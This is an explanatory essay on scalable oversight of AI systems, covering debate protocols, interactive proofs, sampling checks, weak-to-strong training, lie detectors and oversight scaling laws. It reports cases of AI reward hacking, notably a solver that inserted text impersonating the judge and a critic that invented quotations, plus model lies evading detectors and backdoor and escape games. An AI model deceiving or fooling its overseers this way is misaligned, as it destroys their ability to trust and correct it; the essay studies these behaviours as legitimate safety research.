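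The researchers also used prompts to give models true or false beliefs about a topic, and had panels of them discuss the debates. After discussion, the accuracy of panels made up of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, while that of panels of seven drawn from several developers' models rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. The prompts also gave members of the mixed panels different personas, so it is unclear which kind of variety helped. But the results fit the concern that judges with the same blind spots cannot correct each other.

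Elasky and colleagues studied a simpler form of debate. One model, the proposer, answers a problem and defends its answer, and a critic says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then judges whether the answer is correct. They compared this with consultancy, where the proposer defends the same answer without a critic. In both cases, the judge can see the whole problem, and no model has to argue for an assigned position.

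The problems were 976 coding tasks and 120 logic puzzles. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. The last column below covers the transcripts they reviewed in which the judge's verdict was correct, and shows how often the judge worked through the problem itself.

| Task | Stronger model / judge | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked for itself, without → with a critic |
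|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

The first three gains were statistically significant, although the gain for the largest Qwen model shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In these pairs, judges endorsed wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. If the verdicts are used as rewards, endorsing a wrong answer teaches a model to repeat it.

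Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checks what the critic says. In the two critic-judge pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge. These judges also checked less once a critic was present, and tended to summarise its opinion instead. The conclusion is based on only the five pairs it explains, so it needs testing on others. A developer could do that with little effort by measuring the critic and the judge separately before using them together.

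Further rounds added almost nothing. In the three pairs that improved, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. This seems to conflict with the theory, in which more rounds allow a judge to settle harder questions. The extra rounds probably added so little because the critic could often give the judge something to check immediately, such as an input on which the program fails. In the tenancy argument, by contrast, the tenant knew which line to read only after Alice had replied to Bob's first objection.

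### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in too many ways to compare exactly. Some used human judges and some used models, some assigned the debaters a side and others let them choose, and none varied what the judge knew while keeping everything else the same. Still, if the rule that Elasky and colleagues propose for skill is extended to facts, most of the results fit it. The extended rule is that debate helps when it gives the judge skill or facts that she lacks and can use.

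When a judge cannot see the story, a debater can help by quoting the passage that answers the question. When a model judge can see the whole problem and lacks only the skill to solve it, debate helps if the critic has that skill and the judge can confirm what the critic finds. A model judge that already knows the facts has little to gain from debate. Carro and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their mixed results with model judges, and add that a very weak judge may be unable to follow the arguments.

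The human participants' results are harder to explain, because they could not look up anything the debaters said. In the debate about supersonic flight, the honest side mentioned that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. A reader who remembers Concorde can reject the claim that supersonic passenger flight never worked, even if she would not have thought of Concorde herself. Other people may have noticed that only one side gave names and dates. Judging by that is much less safe, because a better liar could invent them.

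In the study by Recchia and colleagues, which included questions about law, reading arguments for both answers did not significantly improve participants' overall accuracy. There was no passage to quote, and most participants probably had little relevant knowledge to recall.

The client with the Irish cottage would have the same difficulty. One system would argue that "all former wills" cancels her Irish will, and the other would argue that it does not. They might narrow the dispute to a single Irish judgment, which she could look up to confirm what the court decided. She still could not tell whether the differences between that case and hers matter. But she would have a precise question for a solicitor, who could answer it much faster than they could review a whole will.

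## Checks that need no expertise: proofs, tests and random samples

A debate works only if the opponent is able and willing to expose a lie. For some claims, a judge who knows nothing about the subject can check them without an opponent by asking questions that a liar would probably get wrong.

Suppose a man who cannot tell red from green is buying two balls of wool. The seller tells him that they are different colours, but they look identical to him. He shows her one ball, puts both behind his back and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. Then he shows her a ball again and asks whether it is the same one. She can always answer correctly if the colours differ, but if the balls are identical, she has to guess and will be right half the time. Her chance of guessing correctly ten times in a row is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

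Computer scientists call this kind of exchange an interactive proof. A powerful "prover" makes a claim, and a weaker "verifier" tests it with questions the prover cannot predict. The exchange is sound if a false claim passes only with a small, known probability, whatever the prover does. It is complete if an honest prover can nearly always convince the verifier of a true claim. The buyer can multiply the one-half probabilities from each round because he tosses the coin again each time, out of the seller's sight, so earlier rounds do not help her guess.

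Soundness means that a false claim rarely passes, but a large share of the claims that pass can still be false. If 999 of every 1,000 sellers had identical balls, about one of them would pass by luck. The one honest seller would pass too, so about half of the accepted claims would be false. Passing also shows only that the seller can tell the balls apart, which she could do with two red balls if one had a loose thread.

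### Why only passed checks count

People who question a chatbot rarely have a test like this, so they tend to ask for an explanation and decide whether it sounds right. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) points out that an explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer, and that one optimised to be plausible may mislead. The paper proposes a protocol in which a person questions one AI system but accepts its claim only if the claim passes checks that have a known chance of exposing a falsehood.

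The claim must be definitely true or false and stay the same throughout. In each round, the person asks for a detail and checks it. She can also ask for clarification, which may help her choose what to check next but adds no evidence. Each passed check adds evidence, and she accepts the claim when the total reaches a level she set in advance. She rejects it if any check fails or she runs out of rounds, although running out does not show that the claim is false.

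Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check when she carries it out correctly, and c the lowest chance that she does carry it out correctly. A false claim then passes with a probability of at most

1 − c × (1 − q)

This assumes the worst case, in which each of her mistakes lets a false claim through. If q is 0.5 and c is 0.9, the result is 0.55. To keep her chance of accepting a false claim below 5%, she needs six passed checks, since 0.55⁶ is about 2.8% and 0.55⁵ is just over 5%. But a true claim also has to pass all six. If every mistake led her to reject it, she would accept a true claim only 53% of the time. More checks would lower that percentage further, so a review can have too many checks.

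Checks with a known q are often hard to find. Zhang and colleagues use one that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977 for checking the multiplication of two tables of numbers. Suppose a bakery supplies several shops. One table lists how many cakes and pies each shop ordered, and another lists how much of each ingredient goes into a cake and a pie. An AI system has worked out how much of each ingredient every shop's order needs. To test its figures, the baker tosses a coin for each ingredient to decide whether to include it. She adds up the amounts of the included ingredients in one cake and in one pie, multiplies these sums by each shop's orders, and compares the results with the AI system's totals for the same ingredients.

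If the only mistake is in one shop's sugar, she finds it whenever the coin includes sugar. If that shop has other mistakes too, they could cancel out. But whatever the other coins show, including sugar changes the shop's discrepancy, so at most one result of the sugar coin can hide the mistakes. So q is at most one half. With 200 ingredients, she does one set of multiplications instead of the 200 in the full calculation.

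In a numerical example, Zhang and colleagues compare five such checks with redoing the whole calculation once, for the same total effort. The five checks accept a false result at most 3.3% of the time and a true one at least 91% of the time. Redoing the calculation could let through 6.2% of false results, above their 5% limit. However, these figures depend on their assumptions about how error-prone each task is for a person. If redoing the calculation is half as demanding as they assumed, it also meets their targets for both false and true results.

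Nobody has yet tested the protocol on people. Zhang and colleagues report conversations between language models in which one model defended an answer and another questioned it until satisfied. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, which is harder.

| Questions | Defender / questioner | False first answers accepted unchanged | True first answers accepted unchanged |
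|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15% | 67% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32% | 25% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 / Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% | 74% |

When the researchers told Sonnet to defend wrong answers to the GPQA questions, Haiku accepted 6% of them. Haiku accepted 9% when they also told Sonnet that it was facing a smaller model, but the difference could be due to chance.

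The questioning models did not have to run any check with a known q, so these results do not test the protocol's guarantee. Haiku was a useful judge on the easier questions, but on the harder ones it accepted false answers at least as often as true ones, which shows why the protocol ignores whether the questioner feels satisfied.

### Rewinding the AI system

A developer might want to train a language model to read hundreds of pages of a company's records and say, for each law, whether the company has broken it. An expert would have to read all the records to check the answers, which is a lot of work for a single training example. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to motivate a protocol that needs far fewer human judgements.

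The developer first has to turn the task into a fixed procedure. This might consist of answering a small question about each page, such as "Does this page record a payment to an official?", and combining the answers into a verdict by exact rules. The AI system runs the procedure and answers every question. The verifier then has to check that the verdict follows from the answers and that the answers are good enough.

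A computer can check that the verdict follows. The AI system writes out its working in an error-correcting code, which makes any two different texts differ in a large share of places. With some further algebra, the computer can then catch even one false step by reading a small part of the working. But if the computer requested several parts in turn, a dishonest system could adjust each reply to fit the earlier requests. Guan and colleagues therefore have the computer save the system's state, request one part, and restore the saved state before requesting another. The system has no record of the other requests, so it cannot adapt to them.

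Code cannot determine whether a particular page records a payment, so the verifier has to ask a person for some of the answers. Checking a random sample of answers is enough only if the procedure is "robust", meaning that the verdict stays the same when a small share of the answers change. Suppose the procedure can tolerate changes to 10% of the answers. If the verdict is wrong, more than 10% of the answers must be wrong, and 18 random checks will fail to find any of the wrong ones at most 15% of the time.

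Under these conditions, the verifier always accepts a correct verdict from an honest system and accepts a wrong one at most a third of the time. Seven repetitions reduce that chance to less than 1 in 2,000. Unlike debate, this protocol does not need one of two AI systems to be truthful, but it gives no protection if the system can keep notes somewhere the verifier does not rewind. It also treats the person's answers as correct by definition.

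Guan and colleagues measured how much work the protocol takes, using pictures of handwritten digits and a simple image classifier in place of the person. The largest computation used the classifier's answers to about 67 million questions, and the verifier needed only about 80 of them. The prover took about 60 times as long as running the computation directly. The computation's output was a majority vote, which, as Guan and colleagues point out, the verifier could have estimated from a similar number of answers without a prover, so the task did not need the protocol.

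They did not test the company example, and many legal questions are not robust. If one email in 500 pages proves that the company paid a bribe, a single changed answer reverses the verdict, and the verifier would have to check every page. The protocol would suit a question such as whether the company usually paid its suppliers late, because no single invoice decides it.

### Proofs and tests that a computer can run

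In a proof assistant such as Lean, a small core program checks every step, so it doesn't matter whether a professor or a chatbot wrote the proof. An author can use the word "sorry" in place of a missing proof step, but Lean reports the gap. A false statement can pass only if the core program has a bug. But the author can still prove the wrong statement, as with the "sorting" program that always returned an empty list.

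Most programs come with tests instead of proofs. One failed test shows that something is wrong, but passed tests cover only the inputs tried. For example, a program that treats every fourth year as a leap year is right for every year from 1901 to 2099 but wrong for 1900 and 2100. A year ending in 00 is a leap year only if it divides by 400. The program is wrong for six of the 800 years from 1600 to 2399, and 100 random tests from that range would miss all six about 47% of the time. Someone who knows the rule would test 1900 and find the fault.

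A machine-checked proof could cover every year. The guarantee for Zhang and colleagues' protocol does not cover claims about what a program does on every input, because a person can check only some of the inputs. Choosing those inputs after the agent has finished also helps, because an agent that knows them in advance can write a program that works only on them.

### What Lean settled in 722 mathematics manuscripts

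On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and sorted the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gave the same share in late November, though it may have been repeating the October figure.

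When a result has a Lean proof, a mathematician can check whether it is true by reading the formal statement and its definitions and deciding whether they match what the manuscript claims, without following the argument. This could save her a lot of work, since some of the manuscripts are very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, it would have gone "straight into the bin".

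Lean cannot show whether a result is new or important, as Techno-Science notes. In August, for example, OpenAI published solutions to ten long-standing problems, all with Lean proofs and no step marked "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof (Quartz, 2026). But experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

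More than half of the main results in the October release had no Lean proof, and only experts can find the mistakes in those. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong plus or minus sign. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that the error invalidated a central argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae later credited outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

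Three withdrawals out of 722 would be an error rate of about 0.4%, but that counts only the errors somebody noticed within a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable. He also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worries most about the proofs that have not been verified in Lean.

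Expert review will take time. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field and thought seven were relevant. Only one had a Lean proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. Since a single wrong sign invalidated three manuscripts, reviewers could also start with the results that others depend on.

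### Sampling a long document

Looking up a citation takes no legal training, but a long brief may contain hundreds of them. If 10% are false and a reader checks n at random, the chance that she misses every false one is

0.9ⁿ

which is about 10% for 22 checks and 5% for 29. The number she needs depends heavily on how common the false citations are.

| Share of citations that are false | Checks for a 90% chance of finding one | Checks for a 95% chance |
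|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5 | 6 |
| 10% | 22 | 29 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 |

These figures are for very long documents. In a shorter one, each genuine citation she checks off leaves a higher share of false ones among the rest. If a brief has 50 citations and five are false, 22 checks miss all five about 5% of the time, not 10%. In the claim against Qatar National Bank, 18 of the 45 cases did not exist. Looking up five at random, at two minutes each, would have taken ten minutes and had a 93% chance of finding at least one of the 18.

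If all 29 citations in a sample are genuine, some of the others may still be false, but a brief with 10% or more false citations would rarely produce such a clean sample. If the reader recognises a false citation only nine times in ten, the chance that n checks find none in a brief with 10% false citations becomes 0.91ⁿ, and she needs 32 checks instead of 29. She should pick the sample at random after the brief is finished. People who choose for themselves tend to pick famous cases, which are the least likely to be invented.

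Sampling works badly when the faults are few but serious. Suppose a brief has 200 citations and only one is false, but the whole argument depends on that case. A random sample of 29 has a 14.5% chance of including it, and the reader would have to check 190 citations to have a 95% chance of finding it. Zhang and colleagues give a similar example, a conference schedule with 100 requirements. If the organiser checks one requirement at random each time and has a 90% chance of judging it correctly, she needs 332 passed checks to keep the chance of accepting a faulty schedule below 5%, so she would do better to go through the whole list once.

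A solicitor who has time to read only 20 of 500 wills has the same problem. If 50 are faulty, she has only about a 12% chance of missing them all, so she can find out whether the chatbot is generally unreliable. But if only one is faulty, and it disinherits somebody's child, she has a 96% chance of never seeing it. She could instead check the clause about the family home in every will and read only a few wills in full. But she would have to know which clauses can do the most damage, so choosing what to check may take more expertise than checking it.

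### When every citation is real

Exact checks need a question with a definite answer, so Zhang and colleagues exclude preferences, creative work and contested judgements from their protocol. They also note that checking a source does not show whether the source is right. A brief could therefore pass all 200 lookups and still be irrelevant, like the filing Judge Wilson received.

Some questions about a case's relevance have exact answers. A litigant with access to a good legal database can find out whether a higher court has overturned the decision and whether it came from a court whose rulings bind the one she is in. Deciding whether the facts are similar enough to hers for the case to help her still takes legal judgement.

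Random sampling can make that judgement quicker. She could ask a lawyer to read the case her argument depends on and 29 others chosen at random, instead of all 200. If the lawyer found all 29 relevant, it would be unlikely that more than a tenth of the rest were irrelevant.

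## Training AI systems on work their supervisors cannot score

A brief stays the same while a lawyer checks a sample of its citations, but a system in training shifts towards whatever scores well. If the supervisor overrates a certain kind of answer, the system can come to give mostly that kind, even if it was rare at first.

Suppose a chatbot can answer questions about wills in two ways. A careful answer deserves 7 marks, and a reassuring answer that skips the exceptions deserves 6. At first the chatbot gives the reassuring answer only 1% of the time. The developer can hire one of two raters:

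- The erratic rater has no favourites, but each of her marks is typically 5 points too high or too low.
- The consistent rater marks careful answers exactly right but always gives reassuring ones 1.5 points too many.

The consistent rater would do better on a test before training, because 99 of every 100 marks she gave would be exactly right. The erratic rater, shown a careful answer and a reassuring one, would prefer the reassuring one, which is worse, about 44% of the time. But her errors average out, like the occasional slips of raters who know the law, so her marks put the careful answer a full point ahead. The consistent rater's marks put the reassuring answer half a point ahead.

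Suppose also that each round of training multiplies the odds of one answer over the other by e^g, where g is the gap between their average marks. With the consistent rater, the odds of a reassuring answer start at 1 to 99 and grow by a factor of e^0.5, about 1.65, each round. The chatbot gives the reassuring answer 60% of the time after 10 rounds and more than 99% of the time after 20. By then, the average mark the rater gives has risen from 7 to 7.5, while the average mark the answers deserve has fallen from 7 to 6. With the erratic rater, the chatbot almost stops giving the reassuring answer.

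Random errors still mean that the developer needs more marks to average them out. A method that is right 99% of the time may be good enough for checking a finished will, but training with it can lead the system to usually produce the kind of work that the method misjudges the other 1% of the time.

### What a strong model learns from a weaker one

If a supervisor's mistakes are scattered enough, a capable system might learn the task from her labels without learning the mistakes. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalisation. Burns and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using a small model in place of the human supervisor. The small model labelled a set of questions, getting some wrong, and the researchers trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. They trained another copy of the large model on the right answers to see how well it could do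 with perfect supervision.

Their measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

The ceiling is the score of the copy that learned from the right answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 78% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered 18 of the 30 points between supervisor and ceiling, so the PGR is 0.6. A PGR of 1 would mean that the wrong labels did not lower the student's score. EleutherAI, a research group that ran similar experiments, points out that a student that copied its supervisor perfectly, including its mistakes, would get a PGR of 0.

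A student can do better than its supervisor because it knows a great deal from its earlier training. The supervisor's labels mainly have to show which of its abilities to use. If the wrong labels follow no pattern, giving the right answer is the simplest rule that fits most of the labels.

OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) describes how Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, which dates from 2019. Ordinary training on these labels left GPT-4 far short of its full ability. When they changed the training to also reward GPT-4 for being confident in its own answers, including those that contradicted the labels, it came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. It even got hard problems right where the smaller model had failed. The team concluded that methods like RLHF may work poorly for systems more capable than people unless researchers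 improve them.

Human supervisors may be harder for a strong model to surpass than GPT-2, because human mistakes follow patterns. A large language model is trained on many pages by people who believe common falsehoods, so it can predict those beliefs well. If lay people labelled questions about inheritance, many would say that a gift to "my children" includes stepchildren. The rule "give the answer most people believe" would then fit their labels better than "give the right answer", and a strong model could learn either. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) repeats a warning from Burns and colleagues that a strong model may imitate errors that are easy to learn. It adds that a weak supervisor with bad aims could pass those on too, but does not test this, for lack of suitable data.

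A direct test would be to train one student model on lay people's labels and another on labels with the same number of mistakes placed at random. If the first student did much worse, the results with GPT-2 would overstate how well models learn from human supervision.

### Training with an opponent

Burns and colleagues trained their student on a fixed set of labels. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers and the supervisor scores each one, so the model can learn to give answers that exploit the supervisor's mistakes. A debate might prevent this if an opponent pointed out the mistakes before the supervisor gave a score.

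*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* provides early evidence from debates about stories. Judges became four percentage points more accurate after the debaters trained against each other. Training a single consultant to persuade the judge did not produce a similar gain.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested whether training with an opponent also improves the answers themselves. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge provides the scores. The researchers chose competition-style mathematics problems with known answers, which they used to measure results but withheld from the judge.

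The solver was a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution eight times, and the solver's reward was the share of favourable verdicts. In the debate version, the solver's model also acted as a critic, writing a short critique for the judge to read. The critic's reward was 1 minus the solver's. A separate run rewarded the solver directly for correct answers, to provide an upper bound for comparison.

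| What determined the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who had read a critique | 74.7% |
| The right answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered (74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63), or about 45%, of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the right answers. The bottom of this scale is a trained solver, whereas the PGR that Burns and colleagues used starts from the weak supervisor. If the scale starts instead from the 66.7% of problems that the judge could solve itself, training with the judge alone recovered about 56% of the gap and debate about 76%.

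A gain of two points is modest. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% chance that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this figure is too high because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The comparison uses three training runs with the judge alone and four with debate.

After accuracy peaked, it fell with the judge alone, even as rewards continued to rise, but stayed near its peak with debate. This is the more useful finding because a developer with no answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, and so needs a method that does not depend on stopping training at the right moment.

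The solver that trained with the judge alone learned to insert comments that read as if the judge or a critic had written them. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and its checking became superficial. Inserting these comments worked on any problem, whereas a mathematical technique works only on some. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is one reason rewards for fooling the judge carried over so well to new problems. When they trained on only a fifth of the problems, the whole process sped up and accuracy on new problems was worse.

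### A critic that also exploits the judge

The critic helped the judge somewhat by pointing out steps the solver had skipped. It also objected to trivial ambiguities, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Its instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded anything, because conceding earned no reward.

In early experiments with no limit on length, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues then penalised critiques over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. They think that training with debate will teach models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the debaters. One disadvantage of the word limit is that a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

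Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, argue that the critic's honesty matters little in itself, because users would see only the solver's first answer and the critic exists to make that answer withstand attack. They hope the critic will behave like a defence lawyer, who argues the case whatever the truth. But they admit that it fell short of this when it wrote in capital letters and called flaws "irrefutable", and that accuracy eventually collapsed in the early runs without a length limit.

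Kenton and colleagues report that another team also trained models to debate mathematics before a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate and, as in the previous experiment, the critic learned to win with spurious objections, but this time the judge's verdicts got worse. The problems were also easier, and the starting model had already nearly mastered them. Kenton and colleagues think this is why the other team limited how long the model could reason.

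A solver can improve while its judge gets worse, because the solver learns from the difference between rewards. Suppose 80% of solutions are right, and the judge accepts 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Its verdicts are then correct 76% of the time. If harsh critiques reduce both acceptance rates by 30 percentage points, its verdicts are correct only 58% of the time. A right solution still earns 0.4 more than a wrong one on average, so training still favours right solutions. The danger is that critiques will reduce acceptance of right solutions more than wrong ones, for example because right solutions are longer and offer more to criticise.

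Kenton and colleagues also tried a weaker judge, which had to answer without reasoning first and in fewer than 50 words. The critic then invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply to the critique made the judge more reliable, and accuracy came close to the level reached with the stronger judge and a critique alone. A reply had made no difference with the stronger judge. Further rounds also added almost nothing in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, where the judges were not deliberately weakened and the debaters were untrained.

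More elaborate kinds of debate may be harder to train. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested prover-estimator debate, in which one side splits a claim into parts and the other estimates the probability of each part. They trained two copies of a small Llama model, with one billion parameters, on questions about long stories. The models settled into uninformative strategies or exploited the estimator's weaknesses. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models can learn in training, not just to the models' small size. But the experiment does not rule out that larger models would succeed.

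Even Kenton and colleagues' experiment is a favourable case, because every problem has one right answer. A judge of legal advice would have to weigh arguments about reasonableness or relevance, and might find it harder to tell a persuasive falsehood from a sound point. Kenton and colleagues name such tasks as the most important to test next.

### Detecting lies before they earn a reward

A developer could also look inside the model for signs that an answer is deceptive. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, studied a method that uses a lie detector to decide which answers an expert should review.

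The detector is a simple formula applied to the numbers a model computes partway through processing an answer. The researchers fit it to examples they have labelled truthful or deceptive. An expensive, reliable rater judges the answers the detector flags, and a cheap rater who is easier to fool judges the rest. The researchers then train a reward model on the ratings in the usual way. The detector is not used after the rating stage, so the model has less opportunity to learn to evade it.

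Hollinsworth and colleagues set the detector to catch 99% of the lies in the training data, and measured how often the trained model lied without being detected. For Meta's Llama models, this rate fell from 34% at 1 billion parameters to 14% at 405 billion. This is encouraging, because a larger model could have been better at learning to fool the cheap rater.

But 14% is still high. A detector that kept catching 99% of lies would miss only one in a hundred, so the trained models were probably telling lies of a kind it was worse at detecting. Training rewards the lies that escape both the detector and the cheap rater, which is the same process that made the reassuring answer about wills take over.

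The method becomes expensive when the detector has learned from a different kind of data. The researchers compared detectors that each caught 90% of lies:

| Data used to build the detector | Honest Llama answers wrongly flagged | Honest Qwen answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The same kind as in training | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| Other collections of lies | 3.7% to 14% | 43% to 67% |

For every 100,000 honest answers, an expert would review 300 needlessly in the best case and 67,000 in the worst. Flagged answers could instead get a low score without expert review. This worked about as well when false alarms were rare, but with a poor detector it would penalize a large share of honest answers.

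All the lies in these experiments came from a dataset in which anyone could identify them by reading the conversation. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that a system that only read the text would have done better than their detector. Lies that leave no trace in the text would be a harder test. A lie detector also doesn't help with honest mistakes, such as a chatbot's false belief that a will can give away a jointly owned house.

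### Using each generation to supervise the next

Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect developers to use current AI systems to score the training of the next generation. People would write the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the rules. If each generation then supervises the one after it, the whole chain depends on every step.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how often such a chain would hold. They borrowed Elo ratings from chess, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. If the overseer has a rating of G and its opponent a rating of H, the overseer wins with probability

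1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer 400 points behind would win about 9% of games. But a model's rating in a particular game can differ from its general rating, because one role may be easier than the other. The researchers took general ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. They had models play four games and estimated how well oversight would work against a system 400 points above the first overseer.

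| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify a hidden killer through discussion and votes | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the true side of a debate | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor notices a fault hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI system from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

The estimates generally fall further as the gap grows. Debate has by far the highest, but its 51.7% is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing. More encouragingly, more capable models were better judges in Debate but no better at misleading judges as debaters. In Backdoor Code, greater capability helped attackers more than auditors, because more capable attackers produced more hidden faults that worked, although those faults were no harder to spot.

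Each estimate assumes the best number of intermediate overseers. Suppose the overseer's role is easy enough to give it a 400-point advantage, and each point of general ability adds a point in the game. A model overseeing an opponent 400 points more capable would then win half the time. If it instead oversees a model halfway between them in ability, and that model oversees the opponent, each step succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. With four smaller steps, the chance that all succeed drops to 52%, because each extra step is another chance to fail.

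The researchers calculated the percentages from lines fitted to their results, not from games against opponents 400 points stronger. In the Backdoor Code games they ran, even the best attackers beat the weakest auditors only about half the time. The 10% estimate must therefore describe attackers more capable than any they tested, and it is reliable only if the trend continues.

The games also leave out much of what makes oversight difficult. The models misbehaved because a prompt told them to, and a model that describes an escape in a story may be unable to carry one out. Engels and colleagues assume that debaters oppose each other, although capable systems might cooperate to deceive the judge. They also treat the steps as independent, but later overseers may miss the same faults as earlier ones. The models also did not learn from playing. The solver in Kenton and colleagues' experiment learned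 to impersonate the judge only through training, so games between untrained players may make overseers look more reliable than they would be in training.

### What laboratories use

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, write that there is "no documented case" of a leading AI laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. They say this in passing while reviewing earlier research, and do not describe searching for counterexamples. Laboratories publish only part of how they train their models, so one could be using such a protocol without having documented it publicly.

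Developers already use AI judges. Elasky and colleagues report that they rely heavily on ratings from experts or other models for tasks such as creative writing, which a program cannot score. Nobody has documented the additional step of giving the judge an opponent's arguments before it decides. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind came close, using a capable model and full-scale training methods, but they present their work as research on mathematics problems and do not claim that any released model learned this way.

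The cost of extra training may be one reason. Debate training needed more steps to reach its peak, partly because half of each batch trained the critic and partly because the researchers had to make smaller adjustments at each step to keep training stable. Researchers have so far measured the benefit of debate training only on tasks with right answers, where a laboratory could use those answers instead.

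The amount of AI work to supervise is growing quickly. Bodkin and colleagues report that AI writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They expect there to be too much of this work for people to review long before it becomes too difficult for experts to understand. This is the 2016 version of the problem, in which a person could judge the work but lacks the time.

Some researchers already use a second copy of an AI system to check the first copy's work. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, who says that people were still reading the code about one model generation ago. Now, he writes, they have "really no choice" but to have a second copy of GPT-6 Astra read what the first produced. The second copy can read everything, but it is likely to miss the same errors as the first.

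## Relying on work that stays unchecked: incentives, liability and limits on use

A second copy of the same AI system may be the best check anyone has time for, and a lot of work gets no independent check at all. People have long relied on mechanics and doctors whose work they could not judge. Some of the protections they developed penalize the agent for bad work, and others limit how much the principal loses from it.

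### How buyers of credence goods protect themselves

Buyers of credence goods, whose quality they cannot judge even after use, have five main protections:

- **Liability.** The seller has to put things right, or pay, if the service was not good enough.
- **Verifiable service.** The buyer can see what the seller did, though not whether she needed it. For example, a mechanic hands over the part he replaced.
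- **Second opinions.** Another expert looks at the same problem.
- **Separating diagnosis from treatment.** The person who says what the buyer needs does not profit from supplying it. Dulleck and colleagues cite a study of Japan, where doctors often sell the drugs they prescribe, which found that their prescriptions responded to the profit on each drug.
- **Licensing.** A public body tests experts before they may sell their services.

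Dulleck and colleagues compared liability and verifiable service in an experiment with 936 students, who traded for 16 rounds in groups of four buyers and four sellers. In each round, a buyer was equally likely to need a cheap treatment, which cost the seller 2 points, or an expensive one, which cost 6. Only the seller knew which treatment the buyer needed. A treatment was worth 10 points to the buyer if it solved the problem and nothing otherwise. Anyone who did not trade got 1.6 points.

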